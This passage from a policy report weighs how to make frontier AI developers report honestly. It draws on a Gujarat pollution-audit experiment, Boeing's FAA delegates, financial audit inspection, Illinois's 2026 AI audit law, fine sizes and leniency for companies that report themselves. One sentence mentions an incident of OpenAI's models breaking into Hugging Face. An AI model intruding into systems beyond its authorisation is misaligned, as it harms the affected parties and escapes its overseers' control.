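Supplier reports would therefore be useful for prompting questions, if suppliers had to report only how much they supplied and to whom. California considered a similar requirement in SB 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to find out whether a customer intended to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

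## Do hired auditors make self-certification honest?

Auditors who depend on a company for their income often report what the company wants, but they report much more honestly under different rules. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid wrongly passed 29% of pollution readings. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the figure fell to about 5%. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but each developer will choose and pay its own.

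### Gujarat's old audit system

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit results unreliable, despite the system's formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. The regulator could also revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most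 common kind of plant in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 factories for new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones for two years.

Under the new rules, each factory had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half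 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of those factories as over the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

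The table covers all the pollutants in the study.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false passes) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors hid nearly two thirds of these violations. Under the new rules, they hid about one in seven. A single mismatch could mean that pollution changed between the two visits, but chance changes would go in both directions, and the auditors' errors mostly favoured the factories.

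Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a factory under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### Effect on pollution

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group influence it.

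The share of pollution readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many stayed over the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits might have changed little if the regulator had not been willing to act on them.

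### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Pay for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at that point, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have contributed.

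Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover real measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but a legislature could not tell from it which part is safe to leave out.

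The new rules did not fix the problem of missing reports. Each year, roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit, with no clear difference between the two groups. Some claimed the rule didn't cover them, and others had closed or chose to risk a penalty. The experiment also lasted only two years, and factories might eventually have learned to bribe the people doing the back-checks.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

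American aviation depends on checkers who are even closer to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays these delegates, and the FAA supervises them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know.

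A House committee's 2020 report described conflicts of interest among the delegates. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that the company judged could be catastrophic. Some delegates knew about the result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure.

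Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the FAA could still have been deceived if it had done more of the work itself. But because of delegation, the FAA knew less about the aircraft and was less able to notice that information was missing.

Congress kept the arrangement but tightened it in 2020, giving the FAA more control over who could serve as a delegate and banning interference with their work. Four years later an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation but could still punish delegates through their salaries and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate thought didn't comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery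 schedule.

Delegation was still in place in 2026, under a three-year renewal that began in June 2025. The FAA had taken back the final inspection of new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft after earlier problems. In autumn 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these inspections again, with the two alternating weeks. That schedule lets the FAA roughly check Boeing's delegates by comparing the faults they find with those its own inspectors find.

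### Financial auditors get inspectors of their own

Listed companies still hire and pay their auditors, as Arthur Andersen's clients did, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now inspects the auditors' work. The board also registers audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions.

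Inspectors often find that an auditor did too little work. In the 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency. The share was 20% at the four largest firms. These figures don't measure how many accounts were false, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits and a company's accounts can be right even if its auditor did too little work.

The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from abroad, where some governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment.

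Inspection also depends on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Congress left the commercial relationship between auditors and clients mostly unchanged. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require it. Auditors still had reason to keep clients happy, which may help explain why so many agreed when companies wrongly declared their controls effective.

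### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had both dropped an audit requirement from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

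The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states. A developer above both must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company that decides the law doesn't cover it will not hire an auditor, so the audit can't expose a false claim that the company is not covered.

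The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

The audit covers the part of the act that deals with frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Incident reports and disclosure statements fall under other parts of the act, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. It could, however, examine whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good, so a developer that promises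 little will find it easier to pass.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't explicitly entitle the auditor to interview staff or test a model.

The auditor delivers its signed report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The developer must keep a full copy while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards. A developer that doesn't get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

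### Illinois compared with Gujarat

The table compares the Illinois rules with both versions of Gujarat's system.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Random assignment | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Developer |
| How the fee is set | Negotiated, often below the cost of the work | Flat rate that covers the work | Negotiated, but can't depend on the result |
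| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced | None required |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |
| Auditor needs state certification | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | Not tested over a longer period | None |
| Who receives the full report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
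| What the auditor checks | Pollution against legal limits | Same | Conduct, mostly against the developer's own framework |

Illinois has adopted none of the four main changes that Gujarat tested. Its rules are stricter than Gujarat's old ones on financial conflicts, but weaker on certification and repeat audits. The ban on paying for a good result is useful but doesn't remove the main conflict, since an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient this year. There are only a few developers to audit, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a large share of its business.

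The comparison may be too pessimistic, because an AI auditor will sign a public report under its own name, and a scandal could destroy its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a market with only a few audit firms, but note that reputation has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

Illinois could pool audit fees fairly easily if it amended its law, because the law already makes developers share the state's administrative costs. The state could also choose each developer's auditor from an approved list. Assigning an auditor for several years would probably work better than choosing again each year, since an auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works.

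Back-checks would be harder. A second auditor could confirm whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model, because that question has a definite answer. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether the developer "substantially complied", so basing their pay on how closely their findings matched would be risky.

### Proposals for stronger audits

Several proposals would go further than Illinois. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for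 audits. These contributors are also among the few people with experience of the work.

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published its own proposal for mandatory independent evaluation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models, could question the company, and would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with its claims about risk. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, similar to Gujarat's central fund, so that evaluators wouldn't depend financially on any one developer.

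A federal discussion draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year by organisations that a federal centre licenses. The centre would receive the results and could suspend an auditor's licence. This resembles the oversight of financial auditors, though developers would still hire their own auditors.

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers how independent organisations assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

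On 7 December California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place third-party auditors in major AI companies. It would also let officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The bill would extend the state's rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

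Auditors who work inside a company can see decisions as people make them, instead of relying on documents the company prepares for a yearly visit. But Boeing's delegates also worked inside the company every day, and some still kept quiet. The Assure Act's auditors will be more independent if the developer can't choose them, set their pay or have them removed.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

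According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in a letter about AB 1405 that audits are costly and that the auditing industry is still developing. Cost is a stronger objection for small software companies than for the developers that Illinois covers. A $5 million audit would cost a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold less than 1% of its revenue. Gujarat's experience also suggests that regulators should worry about very cheap audits, because the auditors may not be doing the work.

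Secrecy is harder to deal with. Auditors could leak trade secrets or details that would help someone steal a model. Illinois addresses this by letting developers control how auditors handle documents, but an auditor that can't keep copies will struggle to defend its findings if the developer disputes them, and others would struggle to check later whether the auditor had been careful. Anthropic proposed forbidding evaluators to copy or disclose confidential information while leaving them mostly free to publish their concerns. A state could also require the developer to preserve everything the auditor saw, so that a second auditor could review it on the developer's premises.

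The shortage of qualified auditors is the most serious practical problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI safety.

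Supporters reply that the delay until 2028 leaves time to train people and write standards, and that a legal requirement will create demand for them. That is plausible, but according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California's registry need not be fully operating until January 2029, a year after Illinois's audit duty begins. Illinois's first auditors may therefore have to develop their methods while being paid by the companies they audit.

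TechNet, one of the three trade groups that complained about the shortage, also objects that developers could face conflicting audit rules in different states. Illinois has partly addressed this by letting developers comply through a state-approved federal standard if that standard includes audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

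## What penalties and leniency make companies report truthfully?

The maximum fines in the California and New York AI laws are too small on their own to deter a large developer from a profitable false statement. Under standard economic reasoning, deterring a lie that brings a release forward by one week could require a penalty of about $29 million, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A study of paper mills suggests that even modest fines can change behaviour across an industry if regulators impose them. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves can also help, but only if those companies think they might otherwise be caught.

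### When does a false statement pay?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. For someone who is indifferent to risk, only the average outcome matters. A false statement then doesn't pay if:

detection probability × penalty > gain

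Dividing both sides by the detection probability gives the size of penalty that deters:

penalty > gain ÷ detection probability

An AI developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. Suppose its framework calls for another week of safety tests before a release, but it skips them and says it ran them. If releasing a week earlier is worth a full week's revenue, and one in three such false statements is discovered (the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for securities fraud), the penalty must exceed $9.6 million ÷ ⅓, or about $29 million, to make the lie unprofitable on average.

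The table compares that figure with the penalties in the two laws.

| Penalty | Average cost of lying if one in three is caught | Time the developer needs to earn that much |
|---|---|---|
| $365,000 (New York, a full year without filing) | $122,000 | 2 hours |
| $1 million (California's maximum; New York's for a first violation) | $333,000 | 6 hours |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a later violation) | $1 million | 18 hours |
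| $28.8 million (the penalty needed) | $9.6 million | 1 week |

Even if the state caught every false statement, California's maximum would cost this developer less than a day's revenue.

A week's revenue overstates the gain, because the developer's existing products would keep selling during the delay and revenue isn't profit. If the new model brought in only a tenth of revenue, the gain would be $960,000 and the penalty would have to exceed $2.9 million, still nearly three times California's maximum. But other assumptions in the example make the required penalty too low. A company that releases a week after its rival might lose customers for good. All large frontier developers earn more than $500 million by definition, and the maximum fine doesn't rise with revenue. False safety claims are also probably harder to detect than false accounts. If only one in ten were detected, the penalty in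 the original example would have to exceed $96 million.

A company that doesn't file a disclosure statement in New York avoids paying its share of the regulator's costs. Under the *Large frontier developer disclosure* section of N.Y. General Business Law, a company that is caught owes that share plus $1,000 a day. If the chance of being caught after a year is one in three, not filing saves money on average when the company's share is more than about $182,000. A $2 million budget split equally among eight developers would exceed that, at $250,000 each. The Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million more for the missing statement, which would raise the break-even share to about $680,000.

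### Bigger fines or better detection?

A state can meet Becker's condition by raising the penalty or by catching more violations. Raising the penalty looks cheaper, because a higher fine requires only a change in the law, while detection requires investigators. A one-in-three chance of paying $30 million and a one-in-thirty chance of paying $300 million both cost a company $10 million on average. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average cost, a state minimises its own costs by spending almost nothing on detection and punishing the few it catches very heavily. But he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

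Offenders don't seem to care only about the average penalty, however. Becker reports a common view among judges that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, and early studies of seven serious crimes usually found the same. In his model, this means offenders like taking risks. Those crimes included robbery and car theft, so the studies provide little direct evidence about companies. But managers have their own reason to gamble, since they may collect a bonus for an early release while the shareholders pay any fine years later. Volkswagen's fraud cost it about $20 billion in American penalties and settlements alone, and the prospect of a huge bill didn't stop managers who knew the official tests had almost no chance of exposing them.

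Raising the maximum fine is a poor substitute for having people who can check what developers say, and heavier fines could also lead developers to make vaguer promises.

### How one fine changed other paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined how 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills responded to real fines between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported two common water pollutants to regulators each month, and 99 mills exceeded a limit at least once. The data contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. That is about $2,700 per violation, so on a simple reading of Becker's condition the fines should have deterred only mills that stood to save very little by violating.

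In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills under the same regulator. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. The effect seems to have faded quickly. Shimshack and Ward estimate a reduction of about 27% in the second year, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Their explanation is that mills don't know how willing a regulator is to punish them, so they learn from what happens to others. Suppose a manager thinks a violation has a 1% chance of leading to a fine, then hears that a nearby mill has paid one and raises the estimate to 5%. The expected penalty is now five times as high, though the law hasn't changed. A manager who sees several violations go unpunished may instead conclude that the regulator isn't serious about enforcement.

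Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only a further 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would cut them by about 7%. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection helped, but less than an extra fine.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 regulators. A more serious problem is that the mills reported their own violations, so after a fine they might have polluted less or lied more. Shimshack and Ward tested for lying by checking whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. This check is useful but not strong, because inspectors had to discuss each visit with managers beforehand. A mill could have run cleanly for the inspector and falsified its reports the rest of the time.

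The mills also had a reason to report honestly that AI developers lack. An employee who deliberately falsified a discharge report could go to prison, whereas the penalty for the pollution itself was a fine on the company. The employee was therefore much safer admitting a violation than hiding it. Neither state's AI law includes criminal penalties for individuals.

Even so, the finding about neighbours is encouraging for states with only a few developers to regulate. Every developer would hear about the first fine within hours, and their lawyers would study it closely. They would also learn from a state's failure to act on an obvious violation. But the effect is unlikely to be as large for AI developers, because a mill that exceeded its limit for a month probably saved far less than a developer could gain from an early release.

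### When does a damaged reputation cost more than the fine?

Legal penalties are only part of what a company can lose by reporting falsely. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 false-accounting cases that US federal authorities brought against companies from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and in more than half of the cases the company itself paid no fine or settlement. But the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as news of the false accounting came out.

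Karpoff and colleagues divided that loss into three parts. About 25% came from investors learning what the company had really been worth, and another 9% from expected fines and settlements. They attributed the remaining 67%, over 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties, to lost reputation, meaning that investors expected the company to sell less and to pay more for finance and contracts.

When the truth came out, shareholders lost each dollar by which the company had inflated its value, plus another $3.08. If one in three such companies is caught, then for each dollar of false value, shareholders gain $1 two times out of three and lose a net $3.08 one time out of three, for an average loss of 36 cents. On this rough calculation, false accounting loses money for shareholders as a group. It may still pay for the managers who decide on it, if they receive bonuses or sell shares before anyone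 finds out.

The estimate of lost reputation is a remainder, so it absorbs any error in the other two parts. It also covers only companies the authorities caught, whose frauds may have been worse than average. But the gap between the legal penalty and the total loss is so large that moderate errors wouldn't close it.

Polluters don't seem to suffer the same loss of reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and also found no significant loss of reputation on average.

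The likely reason for the difference is that a company that publishes false accounts deceives its own investors and lenders, who will demand better terms next time. Polluting a river, by contrast, mainly harms people downstream, who may never have been the company's customers and so have no business to take away.

An AI developer that lies about catastrophic risk is more like the polluter. If it conceals that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public bears the danger, while a business that uses the model to write software loses nothing directly. Customers would probably react more strongly to a lie about something that affects them, such as whether the developer can stop its models from breaking into other companies' systems. Employees and investors might also leave a developer they no longer trusted. These losses could be large, but the evidence on polluters suggests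 that a state shouldn't rely on them to deter lying.

Even the ratio for false accounting wouldn't be enough in the earlier example. A $1 million fine and a reputational loss 7.5 times as large would total $8.5 million, less than a third of the $29 million needed.

### Could other legal costs make up the difference?

A state could seek a separate penalty for each violation. At the maximum rates, California would have to prove 29 violations to reach $29 million. New York would need 11, if a court counted all but the first as later violations. SB 53 limits the fine for each violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer repeats the same false claim in a transparency report and four quarterly summaries, a court might find one violation or five, and the maximum for five in California would be $5 million.

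Private lawsuits are unlikely to add much pressure to report truthfully before a disaster. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law expressly gives private parties no right to sue under it. Investors could still bring a securities claim over a misleading statement, and someone injured by a model could sue for negligence. But they would generally have to show a loss, and a false claim about a catastrophic risk may cause none for years.

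An order to stop using a model would be a much stronger threat. If the order cut off all revenue for the developer in the example, a three-week halt would cost it about $29 million, enough to meet Becker's condition. The cost would also rise with the size of the company, unlike a fixed maximum fine. American regulators had this kind of power over Volkswagen, and the company began to abandon its account when they threatened not to certify its cars for the next year.

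New York's law might support such an order, because it forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, the section with that ban lists only financial penalties, and no court has interpreted it because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. A judge might also hesitate to shut down a model that thousands of businesses rely on because its developer missed a filing. The threat would be more believable if the law let the state block a new release, which customers don't yet depend on.

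### Why charge less to companies that report themselves?

A regulator can also reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how to do this without encouraging more violations.

Let *p* be the detection probability, *f* the penalty for a violator that the regulator catches, and *r* the penalty for one that reports itself. A violator that stays silent expects to pay *p* × *f* on average. It will therefore report itself if:

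*r* < *p* × *f*

The regulator sets *r* just below *p* × *f*. A company deciding whether to break the rule then faces almost the same expected cost as before, so the rule deters it almost as well. If *f* is $30 million and *p* is one third, *r* should be just under $10 million. That is still more than the $9.6 million the developer in the earlier example would gain by lying.

Suppose a regulator oversees 30 companies, 12 of which have broken a rule, and inspects one in three at random. The table shows the average results, using invented numbers and with *r* rounded to $10 million.

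| | No discount | Discount for self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that report themselves | 0 | 12 |
| Companies left to check | 30 | 18 |
| Inspections | 10 | 6 |
| Violations the regulator learns about | 4 | 12 |
| Penalties collected | 4 × $30 million = $120 million | 12 × $10 million = $120 million |

The regulator learns about three times as many violations with fewer inspections, and collects the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as a benefit that violators exchange the risk of a large penalty for a smaller, certain one. With safety rules, reporting also helps because a regulator can't get a problem fixed without knowing about it.

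But the discount for self-reporting works only if a company that stays silent risks being caught. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of detection, a developer would save money on average by reporting itself only if the reduced penalty was below $333,000. If the chance were one in a hundred, the reduced penalty would have to be below $10,000, and neither that penalty nor the small chance of the full fine would deter anyone.

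The model also needs an adjustment for reputation. Let *L* be the business a company loses when its violation becomes public. If it reports itself, it pays *r* + *L* for certain. If it stays silent, it pays *p* × (*f* + *L*) on average. Rearranging gives the new condition for reporting:

*r* < *p* × *f* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

With the same $30 million penalty and one-in-three chance, a $15 million loss of business brings the right-hand side to zero, so even forgiving the whole penalty wouldn't persuade the company to report itself. A regulator can reduce *L* by keeping reports confidential, as New York will do with reports of critical safety incidents, but then customers and investors can't respond to what was reported.

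The same condition suggests that companies will be most open about incidents that are likely to come out anyway, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

### How the EPA rewards disclosure

The EPA has offered discounts like this since 1995 under its Audit Policy. Its civil penalties normally have two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, and the other recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the first part. If it meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic search, such as an environmental audit, it pays a quarter of that part. In either case, the EPA may still collect what the company saved.

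Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a repair, and the seriousness of the violation would add a $300,000 penalty. The factory would pay $500,000 if the EPA caught it. Reporting itself would reduce that to $200,000 if it met all nine conditions, or $275,000 if it had found the problem by chance. Based on these sums alone, it should report itself if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 40% in the first case or 55% in the second. The agency can lower those thresholds by not collecting the savings, but then a company could profit by breaking the law for a while and reporting itself later.

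Recovering only what a company saved wouldn't be enough to deter violations, because a company that is only sometimes caught would still profit on average. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty for seriousness, added to the recovered gain, has to be at least twice that gain. California could borrow this two-part method, since fines linked to a developer's gain would deter violations better than a fixed maximum that ignores it.

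Several conditions stop companies from using the policy only when they are about to be caught. A company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, and before the EPA or another regulator would probably have found it. That period begins when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by avoiding the subject. The company must also cooperate, fix the problem, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent it from happening again.

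A company doesn't qualify if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same site within the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within the past five. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. The EPA has rarely used that exclusion. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused a discount because of harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to agency figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication.

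Besides the discount, the EPA won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the relevant conditions, and it doesn't routinely ask for companies' internal audit reports to start investigations. These protections address the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, in which a company avoids studying its own operations for fear of what it might have to fix.

The EPA does not reduce the penalty for a violation that a company found through monitoring the law already required. SB 53 makes large developers follow their own frameworks, which are supposed to include tests and internal checks. If an AI law had the same condition, a developer that discovered a violation through one of those checks might not qualify for a reduced penalty. A state that wanted developers to come forward would have to leave this condition out or narrow it.

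Companies still use the policy regularly. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) lists 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners in fiscal year 2025. They covered violations at 957 facilities, slightly below the average of about 1,100 a year between 1995 and 2020. The agency also concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases, the most in nine years.

It is disputed whether companies still have as much to fear from staying silent. *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reported that former officials credit the Biden administration for the record results. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, found that in 2025 the EPA concluded more administrative cases, but with much lighter penalties, and historically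 few civil cases in court.

The number of EPA cases is a poor guide to the size of the penalty a company risks. The EPA reports assessing over $652 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, but about $600 million of that came from three settlements over illegally imported vehicles and engines. The other cases, more than 2,100 of them, averaged roughly $25,000 each. Fines of that size can still matter, as in the case of the paper mills, but a company deciding whether to confess to a serious violation will care more about how the EPA treats similar violations.

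### What do companies choose to disclose?

Reduced penalties seem to lead companies to disclose mostly minor violations. In a 2004 study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies had disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and often concerned paperwork.

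Kaplow and Shavell's condition suggests one reason. If the discount is the same for everyone, companies will confess to the violations that are least harmful to reveal and easiest to discover. Admitting to a missing report does a company little harm, and a regulator can notice the gap anyway. Admitting to secret pollution could bring lawsuits, expensive repairs and bad publicity. Another possibility is that companies careful enough to audit themselves commit more minor violations than serious ones.

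Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favourable conclusion in 2011. They found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less afterwards, and Toffel and Short thought the improvement justified this. Fewer inspections alone could reduce the number of recorded violations, but that wouldn't explain the better environmental performance.

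The two studies are compatible, because a company can confess to something trivial and still be better run than one that confesses to nothing. A regulator can reasonably treat a disclosure as a sign that someone at the company is looking for problems, but it shouldn't assume that the company has revealed its worst ones. An AI developer offered a lower penalty for confessing would probably admit to late summaries and missing sections before it admitted that managers had ignored a dangerous test result. If the state then checked that developer less often, a few harmless confessions could protect it from closer scrutiny.

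### Do the AI laws give credit for coming forward?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act promises a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own violation. New York's section on disclosure statements contains no such reduction, and Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws mentions none in either. California's fines depend on the violation's severity, so the Attorney General could seek a smaller fine from a company that reported itself, but a company can't count on that when deciding whether to report.

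New York's daily penalty gives companies that miss the deadline some reason to file. A company that files 100 days late owes up to $100,000, and each further day can add another $1,000. But filing late doesn't reduce what the company already owes, and it draws attention to the missed deadline.

For more serious violations, the current penalties can make lying cheaper than confessing. Suppose a developer breaks its own framework and California always seeks the maximum penalty. The developer would pay $1 million if it admitted the violation. If it falsely claimed to have complied and was caught, it would pay $2 million, half for the original violation and half for the lie. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, lying would cost $667,000 on average. Confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were above one half.

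New York's higher maximum for later violations could reverse that result. If a court treated the lie as a later violation, the developer would risk $4 million by lying, or $1.33 million on average, compared with $1 million for confessing. Confessing would then be cheaper whenever the chance of detection was above one in four. This is only because the lie would carry a heavier penalty than the violation it conceals, as it also does under American water law when a mill falsifies its reports.

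The states may not need new legislation to reduce fines for developers that report their own violations. The EPA's Audit Policy is a statement of how the agency will use its discretion, and the attorneys general of California and New York could publish something similar. For example, they could promise to seek no more than a tenth of the maximum fine from a developer that reports a violation within 21 days and corrects it. But at California's current maximum, that promise would save a developer at most $900,000, and it would be worth much less to one that didn't expect to be caught.

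## How far can outsiders check an AI developer's statements about itself?

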